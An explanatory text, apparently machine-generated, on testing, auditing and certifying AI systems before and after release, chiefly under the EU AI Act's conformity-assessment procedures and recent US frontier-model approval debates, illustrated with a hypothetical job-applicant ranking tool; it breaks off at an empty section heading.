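# Assessing AI systems before and after release: testing, auditing and certification, and the access they need

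## What it means to assess an AI system before and after release

Assessing an AI system means checking whether it meets set requirements, such as reaching a given accuracy, treating men and women alike, or keeping records of what it did. Governments and buyers have long asked for such checks on physical products. Timing matters more with AI because developers keep changing a system after release, and because the people and data involved in its use differ from those in the laboratory. There are broadly four approaches. An outside body can certify the system before release. The provider (the organisation that develops the system and markets it under its own name) can assess it and answer to public authorities. The provider can release it without a prior check and face liability if it does harm. Finally, independent auditors can examine it repeatedly while it is in use.

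Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and updates it every month. After one update, the software ranks applicants from one group lower than before, though their qualifications have not changed. No error message appears, and the employers who use the software (its deployers) see a list of names that looks much like last month's. This raises the question of who would notice the change, when, and from what evidence.

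### The tools

The general term for this kind of checking is conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard of the two main international standards organisations, defines it as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. EU law has a similar definition, which Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, trace to a 2008 regulation. Under that regulation, the requirements may concern a product, process, service, system, person or body. An assessment can also find that the requirements are not fulfilled.

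A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation, and it can be detailed or general. "Shortlisting rates for men and women may differ by at most two percentage points" is detailed. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is general enough that two competent assessors could disagree about whether a system meets it, even given the same figures.

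Assessors have several tools, and it is easy to run them together:

- **Testing** measures a characteristic by a set procedure. A tester might feed the ranking software pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and measure how far apart it places them.
- **Inspection** is an examination that ends in a judgement on whether the thing conforms. Where the requirements are general, the inspector relies on professional judgement.
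- **Auditing** means gathering information and evaluating it against criteria. The auditor has to fix the criteria before starting, or there is no telling which information is relevant.
- **Certification** is a statement by an outside body that the system meets the requirements. When the provider makes the statement itself, the term is declaration.

A test result is only part of the evidence an audit needs. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that has to keep a minimum accuracy when testers add a stated amount of noise to the pictures. A pass is evidence only about that type and amount of noise, not about blur, fog or a change in lighting. An auditor has to decide whether the tests, together with logs, monitoring data and documentation, are enough to support the provider's claim, and has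 to state the limits of that conclusion. How much of this an auditor can do depends on access. Black-box access allows an auditor to send the system inputs and read its outputs, white-box access to inspect the model's parameters and computations, and outside-the-box access to see the code, data and internal test results around it.

A certificate comes last and can be no more reliable than the assessment behind it. ISO/IEC note that a certificate does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

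In the same vocabulary, validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, while verification confirms that a claim about past events or results already obtained is true. Before release, an assessor can verify that the ranking software passed its tests in March, but can only validate the claim that it will treat next year's applicants fairly. A year later, someone with the right records could verify whether it did.

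Evidence also goes out of date. Owotogbe and colleagues list the usual causes: the incoming data changes, the provider changes the model, or the conditions of use change. The standard remedy is surveillance, which in the ISO/IEC sense means repeating assessment activities so that an earlier statement of conformity stays valid. If the system no longer meets the requirements, the body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it. (In market surveillance, by contrast, public authorities inspect products already on sale.) It is hard to decide how often to repeat the work for software that changes monthly, because each test describes only the version tested.

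### Who does the checking, and on what

An ISO/IEC standard sorts assessments by who carries them out. A first-party assessment is done by the organisation that provides what is being assessed. This includes work by an outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control, so hiring such a consultant to carry out an internal audit does not make the audit independent. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest, such as an employer who tries out ranking software before buying it. The standard also counts regulators as second parties when they enforce product law on behalf of consumers and the public. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

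In this vocabulary, independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, while impartiality means objectivity about the outcome, which can be understood as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. An assessor can be independent without being impartial. For example, a testing firm that no provider controls may still hope that a provider will give it a contract next year. Accreditation exists partly for this reason. An authoritative body, often acting under public law, attests that a testing or certifying organisation is competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

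An assessor can examine the AI system itself or the organisation behind it. Assessing the organisation means examining its quality management system, which covers how it collects data, who approves updates, what tests a new version must pass and how it handles complaints. Assessing the AI system gives direct evidence about its behaviour, but only for the version tested. Evidence about the organisation's procedures also applies to future versions, but it is indirect, because a company with sound procedures can still release a bad update.

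In the ranking case, a test of the software in January would miss a fault introduced in June. An audit of the company in January might find that nobody compares group outcomes before an update goes out, or that the method used is too crude, and either weakness would allow the June fault to go undetected. Assessors usually want both kinds of evidence, and the EU's procedure for outside assessment of biometric systems covers the quality management system as well as the technical documentation.

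### Where the EU model comes from

The EU's rules for assessing AI grew out of its law on goods. Until the mid-1980s, European legislators wrote detailed technical requirements for each sector, and progress was slow because every member state had to agree to them. The Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) limited legislation to essential requirements, chiefly for safety, and left the technical detail to standards organisations. The standards were voluntary, but national authorities had to presume that products which followed them met the essential requirements. Manufacturers could use another method if they proved that their products met those requirements. Products that did so could circulate throughout the Community.

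This scheme did not generally require outside approval before sale. The ministers barred member states from setting up general pre-market controls unless a directive for a particular sector called for them, and warned against reading the scheme as a demand for third-party certification in every case. A manufacturer's own declaration could be enough. In return, the scheme from the start let authorities spot-check products already on the market. They had to act against a dangerous product even if it carried a valid certificate, and then tell the Commission whether the fault lay in the product, in how a standard had been applied, or in the standard itself.

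In 2008 the EU rebuilt this system as the New Legislative Framework. According to Jacobs and colleagues, private bodies check products, and each country's single national accreditation body assesses and monitors those bodies. Legislators drafting a new product law can choose from eight standard procedures, lettered A to H, which differ in how much they involve anyone besides the manufacturer.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, extended the model to AI in its 2020 White Paper. It considered that high-risk applications needed an objective assessment before release, which it suggested could include checks of the algorithms and the data used in development. If a product already went through conformity assessment, the AI check should be part of that assessment. At the launch, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen compared AI with cars, chemicals, cosmetics and toys, as Fox Business'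 *EU eyes AI regulation. Here's what it could mean* reported: "They have to be tested and certified before they enter the Single Market."

The comparison with toys is limited because an AI system, unlike a toy, can keep changing after it is sold. The European Commission recognised at least part of this difficulty when it noted that systems which learn from experience might need repeated assessment over their lifetime. It also noted that some requirements, such as the duty to give users information, are not suited to a check before release. It wanted authorities to continue monitoring and enforcement after release, with adequate documentation and, where appropriate, the chance to test the system themselves, because risks to fundamental rights depend on context. The ranking software, for example, may show a bias only among applicants for one kind of job.

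### Which systems need an assessment in the EU

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

One route is through product law. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself, and those laws must also require third-party assessment of the product. The listed laws cover medical devices and toys, among other products. The AI's status therefore depends on how hazardous legislators considered the product, often well before anyone put AI in it. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body, argue that the resulting classification takes too little account of risks specific to AI. The argument for the arrangement is that it spares manufacturers two separate assessments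 of one product, which the Commission had wanted from the start.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, has since narrowed the product route. AI that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation also moved machinery into the part of Annex I where the Act's requirements apply only through the sector's own legislation.

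The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. The list is meant to protect fundamental rights as much as physical safety. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or does not materially influence a decision. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

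The White Paper of 2020 would have treated all AI for recruitment as high-risk. The Act's exemption leaves room for some recruitment tools, perhaps one that only puts CVs into a common format. Software that ranks applicants would be hard to exempt, because a ranking is meant to influence the decision. Without an exemption, the provider would assess the software itself under a procedure called internal control, which doesn't involve a notified body (an outside organisation that a member state designates to carry out assessments).

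None of this binds the ranking company yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation, which the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026 and which took effect on 27 July, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Its recitals attribute the delay to late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026 and covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. Those who follow it will be presumed to comply once the Official Journal cites it. The other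 standards are still in development.

The postponement also affects software that is updated often. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that releases its ranking software in November 2027 and updates it monthly will therefore need to decide whether each update is a significant design change, and an update that lowers one group's rankings may be only a small engineering change.

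Actual laws mix the four models, as the EU's does. In their plain form they compare like this:

| Model | Who checks | When | With what access | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification before release | An outside body | Before release, and again after major changes | Technical documentation and quality management system; data or model where needed | No certificate and no sale; later, suspension or withdrawal of the certificate |
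| Self-assessment, policed by authorities | The provider, then public authorities | Provider before release; authorities at any time afterwards | Provider: everything; authorities: documentation first, more on demand | Provider must fix the fault; authorities can order correction or withdrawal and impose fines |
| Release first, controls afterwards | Regulators, courts and people who suffer harm | After a complaint or incident | Often only outputs at first; more through investigation or litigation | Damages, penalties, orders to change or stop |
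| Repeated independent audits | Auditors independent of the provider and its customers | At intervals throughout use | Anything from black-box to white-box and outside-the-box | Adverse findings and a demand for repair; sanctions depend on the law or contract behind the audit |

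## Certification by an outside body before release

Where the law requires outside certification, a provider may not sell its system until an independent body has examined it and issued a certificate. The provider carries the burden of proof, because an inconclusive examination keeps the system off the market. Under the other three models, a system can reach its users before anyone outside the company has looked at it.

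The argument for the stricter rule begins with harms that nobody can undo. A stadium might use face-recognition software to check visitors against a list of banned spectators. If the software mistakes a visitor for someone on the list and the police detain her overnight, no later court judgment can reverse the night she spent in a cell. An error in a medical device may kill the patient. Fines and damages come after the harm, and at best they make the provider more careful in future.

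They also depend on somebody noticing a problem. The visitor may never learn that software picked her out, and a job applicant whom software ranks 300th doesn't see the other rankings. If a system is wrong slightly more often for one group, each member of that group sees only one decision, and a wrong one looks like bad luck. A tester who runs thousands of cases before release may see the pattern.

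The European Commission proposed to end outside checks of training and test data for AI in regulated products. BSI (2026), a British certification group that assesses medical devices for the EU market, objected to letting providers judge their own work. It warned that without those checks, "bias, data gaps or inappropriate data use may go undetected". BSI sells such assessments and stood to lose work, but its point still holds, because a provider that has overlooked a gap in its data will not mention it in its documentation.

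### The procedure for biometric systems

EU legislators accepted these arguments for only one of the areas listed in Annex III, biometrics. Jacobs and colleagues explain that biometric systems are the only ones on the list that may need a notified body. These include systems that identify people at a distance, categorise them by their biometric data or recognise their emotions. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place, may choose between internal control and a notified body. Any other provider must use a notified body. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. Hiring software goes through internal control, even though a rejected applicant is no more likely than a visitor to a stadium to notice a fault.

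Providers of biometric systems cannot fully apply standards that are unfinished, so every provider will need a notified body until the standards bodies finish their work or the Commission adopts common specifications.

The Act sets out the procedure in Annex VII. According to the text in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body assesses both the provider's organisation and the system itself:

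1. The provider applies for an assessment of its quality management system. It lists the AI systems that this covers, supplies the documentation for each, and declares in writing that it has not filed the same application with another notified body. The declaration stops a provider from applying to several bodies at once and keeping the kindest answer.
2. The notified body audits the quality management system and gives a reasoned decision. The provider must report any later change it plans to make to the quality management system, and the body decides whether a new assessment is necessary.
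3. The provider files a second application, for the technical documentation of the particular AI system. The notified body checks it against the requirements for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns these into questions, such as whether a risk management system is in place and whether the provider used high-quality data for training and testing.
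4. The body can ask for more evidence or further tests, and under certain conditions it can examine the data and, as a last resort, the model. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests of its own.
5. The body issues a certificate or refuses one, giving detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before it can apply again.
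6. After certification, the body audits the provider periodically to see whether it follows its approved procedures. It can visit the premises where the provider develops the system, and it can test the certified system again. Annex VII does not say how often these audits must take place.

Much of the assessment consists of reviewing documents. The outside body has to run its own tests only if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, so a certificate can be based entirely on tests that the provider designed and ran. How easily a body is satisfied will matter a great deal, and this may differ between bodies. The German testing organisation VDE expects a forthcoming standard, prEN 18285, to make assessments more consistent by setting out their phases and the type of evidence needed for each requirement.

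Under Article 44 of the Act, a certificate lasts at most four years for a system listed in Annex III and at most five for AI covered by product law. The body can renew it for the same period after a reassessment. The 2026 amendments did not change these limits. Software updated monthly could go through nearly fifty versions during a four-year certificate. The provider must tell the body beforehand about any change that could affect compliance.

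If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. Providers can appeal. A certificate does not protect them from claims for damages, and Jacobs and colleagues advise them to look for weaknesses that the official procedure doesn't cover.

The Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment that the Act requires before release if a provider builds a system on its own general-purpose model, or if the system forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. BSI complained that the Commission's proposal only provided that the office "may entrust" this work to notified bodies, and asked for a more predictable role. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), provides that the Commission "shall entrust"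 the work to them. The bodies act on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays.

### AI inside regulated products

When AI serves as a safety component in a medical device, a lift or a toy, the manufacturer instead follows the assessment procedure that already applies to the product, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. That procedure takes precedence even if the system also has a use listed in Annex III, as a medical device that recognises emotions might.

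Jacobs and colleagues listed every procedure in the AI Act and in the product laws it refers to, and marked which ones a manufacturer may use for each category of product, alone or in combination. They found that each of the EU's eight standard procedures is available for some product. The procedure most similar to Annex VII is a variant called H1, in which a notified body assesses the manufacturer's full quality system and also examines the design. Few of the product laws allow it.

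Many of the other procedures suit hardware. For protective equipment in the middle risk class, a notified body examines the type, and the manufacturer itself then checks that production matches the approved type. An ordinary helmet that matches the approved type will protect its wearer equally well, so the main danger after approval is a fault in manufacture. With software, every copy is identical, and the danger is that it behaves differently as its data, users or surroundings change. A check on production would not catch that.

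Jacobs and colleagues say that an assessment of AI should include an examination of the provider's organisation, because a single inspection of a system that keeps learning, or whose workings are opaque, is "inconclusive". The assessor needs to know how the provider handles unexpected behaviour. They also call for continuing surveillance under operating conditions, because only observation over time can show whether the provider follows its own procedures and whether the system still complies. They give the example of a system that becomes more biased through a feedback loop, in which its outputs influence the data it later receives. Several of the procedures in their table required neither an audit nor surveillance of the quality management system.

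Jacobs and colleagues finished their analysis before legislators settled the 2026 amendments, and the final text meets much of their criticism. The Commission had proposed to add an audit of the quality management system for AI in regulated products, but to drop the provisions on examining data and testing the system. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would replace the old weakness with its opposite, because where a product law relied on quality assurance alone, a body could approve the organisation without examining its AI. BSI also asked for the provisions to be restored. The European Union kept them and added the quality audit and the surveillance, so an outside assessment now has to cover the organisation as well as the system.

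High-risk status still depends on whether the law governing the product requires a third-party assessment, so some dangerous products are not classed as high-risk. The most serious gap Jacobs and colleagues found concerns custom-made medical devices. Custom-made diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient can fall into the highest risk class for medical devices, but the law requires no third-party assessment of it unless it is implantable. The AI Act therefore does not treat it as high-risk, and its provider is exempt from all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including certification. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably did not intend this.

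Manufacturers of some other products can avoid assessment by a notified body if they apply harmonised standards. On a strict reading of the original Act, this option might have meant that the AI in those products was not high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues argued for a wider reading, under which the Act's requirements still apply, and the amended text supports this reading. Manufacturers can use the option only if they have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

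For machinery, which has left this route, the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The shortage of notified bodies

A certificate is worth little if the certifier isn't competent to judge the system, so EU countries have to check certifiers first. A certifier applies to a national notifying authority and shows that it is competent and independent, preferably through accreditation. If the authority is satisfied, it designates the certifier and notifies the Commission and the other member states.

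The association of European accreditation bodies recommends accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services, for Annex VII work. In some product sectors it recommends a standard for auditors of management systems, with extra requirements on product knowledge. Jacobs and colleagues criticised much about the procedures but concluded that these requirements on the assessors are largely adequate.

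A designation under the AI Act covers only certain kinds of AI. The 2026 amendments introduced codes for biometric systems, for each group of regulated products and for different technologies. There are separate technology codes for systems that process text, systems that process images, generative AI, and systems based on "emerging" technologies, including AI agents. Authorities can thus recognise a body's expertise in medical imaging without also letting it certify AI agents.

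The rules on designating bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Notification*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. But a country has to name a notifying authority before anyone can apply to it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act's implementation, found that only nine of the 27 member states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority by 17 June 2026. The position was only partly clear in twelve others, and six had designated neither.

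The bodies that certify medical devices had anticipated the problem. Their European association, Team-NB, called the timelines tight in its April 2025 position paper, *European Artificial Intelligence Act*, and welcomed talks on coordinating designation between countries. That October, Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that the association had warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" AI regulation.

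After the Council and Parliament agreed on the 2026 amendments, Team-NB estimated that designation procedures might start in early 2027, once the EU and national governments had adopted the necessary implementing acts. If that is right, no medical-device body has an AI Act designation yet in December 2026. For biometric systems, the number of designated bodies is probably zero or close to it. The Commission must keep a public list of designated bodies, according to the European Commission's *Article 35*, so any change should appear there.

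These delays helped to postpone the whole timetable for high-risk systems. Team-NB doubts that the extra year for regulated products is enough. It argued that governments had let almost two years go by largely unused, and that less than two would remain to designate the bodies and then have them assess every device. It expects bottlenecks towards the end. The late standards make things worse, because without them more manufacturers need the complex procedures.

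As a stopgap, the European Union has allowed bodies that already certify products under the listed laws to assess the AI in those products too, if authorities have checked their independence and the competence of their staff. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article itself gives only the application deadline. If the recital is correct, the power will end six months before the rules for regulated products take effect. A manufacturer could get an early assessment while the power lasts, but if its usual body were still waiting for designation in the spring of 2028, that body could not assess the AI.

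### Objections and replies

This experience supports the most practical objection to outside certification, that too few people can do it. A device maker could have a sound product and still miss its launch because no assessor is free. BSI replies that certification bodies will invest in AI expertise if they know when demand will arrive. It therefore opposed the Commission's idea of tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards and asked for fixed dates, which the final law contains. BSI also argued that postponement leaves people without the Act's safeguards for longer. In emergencies, authorities can allow a particular system into use for a limited period before its assessment is complete, for example to protect life and health or public security.

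BSI wants authorities to treat AI as an extension of an existing designation, so that a body would only have to prove its new AI skills. That would save time and keep the most important check. The stopgap is harder to defend on that point. BSI noted that authorities assessed the staff of medical-device bodies for their competence to judge medical devices, before the AI Act existed. Such a body may understand the clinical risks of a scanner well but know little about how to find bias in the data behind its software.

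The objection about cost is harder to assess, because the cost depends so much on the state of the provider's paperwork. Team-NB (2025) told the Commission that assessments are expensive, and blamed frequent changes in the rules and their interpretation, which leave companies unevenly prepared. If so, stable rules would make certification cheaper. The 2026 amendments instead try to reduce the burden by cutting paperwork, though someone still has to pay for the tests. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and manufacturers can include the AI requirements in their existing quality management system.

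The case for paying for outside certification is strongest where an error is irreversible and hard for the victim to see. It is weaker for systems whose mistakes users can spot and correct, so the EU's decision to reserve outside assessment for a minority of systems makes sense. The exact line, which separates hiring software from emotion recognition, is harder to justify.

### Approval of frontier models in the United States

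EU notified bodies assess a system for a stated purpose. In the United States, the debate about approval before release concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. No federal law requires approval for these models, but the government has kept some of them from the public.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an article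 in the law and national security publication Lawfare, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

Under this arrangement, a developer can release a model unless officials step in, so the burden of proof formally lies with the government. But a developer that expects officials to step in has a strong incentive to satisfy them first. The government can act fast, which is an advantage if a model is dangerous. However, a company that applies under Annex VII can read the requirements beforehand, and it receives written reasons if the body refuses. In early November 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the tests are good or whether officials apply them equally to competing companies.

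Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would give approval a legal basis, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

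US bills differ in who would bear the burden of proof. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the EU procedure, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet, so the regulator would presumably have to show that a model is dangerous before blocking it.

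The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could gather their own evidence instead of relying on what the developer chose to submit, which would make it easier for the government to carry the burden of proof. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. That would give the new regulator time to find evaluators, though the EU had longer and still ran short of notified bodies.

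## Self-assessment by the provider, policed by public authorities

The shortage of qualified assessors has held up outside certification in the EU, and it helps to explain why most providers there will assess their own systems. Recital 125 of the AI Act describes outside assessment as important for high-risk systems. But professional certifiers had experience in product safety, and AI used in hiring or lending poses different risks, so legislators limited outside assessment of such systems, "at least in an initial phase". Providers of software that ranks job applicants, scores exams or rates people's credit use a procedure called internal control, in which they check their own systems and declare that the systems comply. Public authorities can examine a system once it is on the market.

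This arrangement would have advantages even if assessors were plentiful. The developers of the ranking software know what data they trained it on, which approaches they tried and dropped, and what their customers complain about. An outside assessor has to learn all this from documents the developers wrote. The provider can also repeat its checks whenever it changes the software, without waiting for an assessor. And the method is familiar, since the CE mark on most electrical goods in European shops rests on the manufacturer's own declaration.

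The provider also takes a legal risk when it signs. If it breaches its duties, including the duty to carry out a proper assessment, authorities can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Authorities can also fine a provider up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for answering their requests with incorrect or misleading information.

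How well this deters a careless provider depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose the ranking company is small, with a turnover of €10 million, so the maximum fine is €300,000. If it thinks the chance of discovery is one in a hundred, the expected fine is at most €3,000, and a thorough test for bias could easily cost more. If the chance is one in three, the expected fine is up to €100,000, and the test looks cheap by comparison. Companies have other reasons to be careful, such as their reputation, but self-assessment works much better if authorities check for violations.

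### The internal-control procedure

Annex VI of the Act, *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, sets out the procedure in four short points. It requires the provider to make three checks.

The provider begins with its quality management system, which must meet Article 17. The requirements include written procedures for design, testing, data management, changes to the system and incident reports, and a statement of who in the company is responsible for what. The ranking company would need a rule on who may approve a monthly update and which tests it must pass first.

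Next, the provider examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets each of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For data, the company would have to show that the past hiring records it trained the system on are relevant and sufficiently representative, and that it looked for biases in them. For human oversight, it would have to show that a recruiter can understand a ranking well enough to overrule it.

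Finally, the provider checks that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the system after release match the documentation. If the documentation describes a monthly comparison of shortlisting rates for men and women, the provider must have a working method for doing so. Of the three checks, this one is the most likely to expose documentation written only to satisfy the law.

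Annex VI leaves a lot to the provider's discretion. It doesn't require new tests or bar the engineers who built the system from assessing it. Nobody outside the company has to read the technical documentation before release.

Once the checks are complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the system, names the person who signed, lists any standards the provider relied on, and states that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. The provider keeps the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years. After signing, the provider also affixes the CE mark, which for software can appear on screen. Buyers can tell whether a notified body took part, because its identification number then appears next to the mark.

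The last step is registration in an EU database. The public entry gives the system's purpose and includes a copy of the declaration, so a rejected applicant could find out that the ranking software exists and that its provider considers it compliant, but would not find the test results there. Systems for policing and migration go into a section closed to the public, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

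The provider must repeat the procedure after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. VDE explains that changes the provider determined and documented in advance need no new assessment.

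This exception is nearly necessary for software that changes monthly, but it also gives the provider an incentive to describe future updates broadly. If the ranking company wrote in January that it would retrain the model every month on new hiring data, it could argue in June that the faulty update was part of the plan. An authority might answer that the company planned for retraining but not for a drop in one group's rankings. The provider also makes the first decision about whether the plan covered the update, and an authority will disagree only if it hears about the update.

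### Harmonised standards and the presumption of compliance

Under Annex VI, the provider checks its system against requirements that are often vague. An engineer cannot test for "appropriate" accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these legal requirements into technical specifications, for example by defining how to measure a difference in outcomes between groups.

The European Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard, and their committees draft it and approve it by consensus. The Commission then reviews the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The law then presumes that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's request to the standards bodies limits this presumption to the parts of the Act that a cited standard deals with, so a standard on logging would give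 no presumption about bias. An authority can still find that a system falls short, but it has to show why.

The Commission made its request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. In April 2025, the month of the first missed deadline, CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026 so that the standards would reflect the state of the art and have the members' consensus. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission did not set the August deadline until June 2025, after CEN-CENELEC had announced the delay.

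The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, took several months to gain legal effect. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*) and had published it by the end of July (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The reference appeared in the Official Journal in October. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a service that tracks digital regulation, dates the standard's entry into force to 14 October.

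So the ranking company can already follow a recognised standard for the first of its three checks. The second check, on the system itself, is harder to prepare for. Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's quality portal, lists drafts still in development on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, and concepts and measures for dealing with bias. The bias draft matters most for hiring software.

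A provider can comply without standards, but it then has to choose its own fairness measure and threshold, and defend both if an authority asks. Authorities face the same uncertainty, because they would have to prove a breach of a requirement that nobody has made precise.

Since standards will settle so much, it matters who writes them. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that drafts the AI standards. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry and summarised the complaint as saying that the public could not see who sat on the committee, whose interests they represented, or the minutes of its meetings. The group also argued that big technology companies prevailed there.

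The inquiry ended in November 2026 with the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. She also suggested how the Commission could encourage the bodies to be more open. The ruling concerns the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether companies have too much influence in the committee. Consumers had some voice on EN 18286 at least, because experts from ANEC, which represents them in European standardisation, contributed from the beginning.

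### Monitoring and incident reports

The provider must draw up a plan for monitoring its system after release, as part of the technical documentation, and then collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Much of the data has to come from deployers, who see the system in use. They must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority. A provider that discovers a breach must correct it at once, or withdraw, disable or recall the system.

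Serious incidents have to go to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The Act counts four kinds of harm as serious: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. There is also an outer limit, counted from the day it learns of the incident:

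- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement

The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must investigate the cause, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil the investigation. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. Medical-device makers already report accidents under their own legislation, so under the AI Act they have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. To make reports comparable, the Commission drafted guidance and a reporting template and took comments on them until 7 November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

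This works best for harm that somebody notices. A hospital, for example, will investigate a death. If the June update of the ranking software leads employers to discriminate against one group, that may well be a serious incident, since EU law prohibits discrimination in hiring. But the deadlines start only once someone knows about it, and no single employer is likely to notice. The provider would have to find the pattern through its monitoring plan, and it would have nothing to report unless it had planned to compare groups and employers sent back the necessary data.

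### What an authority can do about a risky system

A market surveillance authority can open an evaluation if it has sufficient reason to believe that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The reason might be an incident report, a press article or a complaint. Anyone who suspects a breach may submit a complaint. The authority then checks the system against all the Act's requirements. It can demand the documentation and, under stricter conditions, data and source code. If fundamental rights are at risk, it must work with the national bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies.

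If the system fails, the authority tells the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes the system away from deployers who already have it. If the provider does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, and must tell the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries follow it. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

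Authorities can also act in two situations where the paperwork appears to be in order. They can evaluate a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk, and fine the provider if it chose that classification to avoid the rules. And they can demand action on a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

Even if a provider follows every step of Annex VI in good faith, authorities could still take the ranking software off a market within weeks. This is the main strength of the approach, which allows systems onto the market quickly and lets authorities concentrate on the ones that look dangerous. To do that, authorities need staff, technical skill and some way of finding out which systems to examine.

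### The authorities and their record so far

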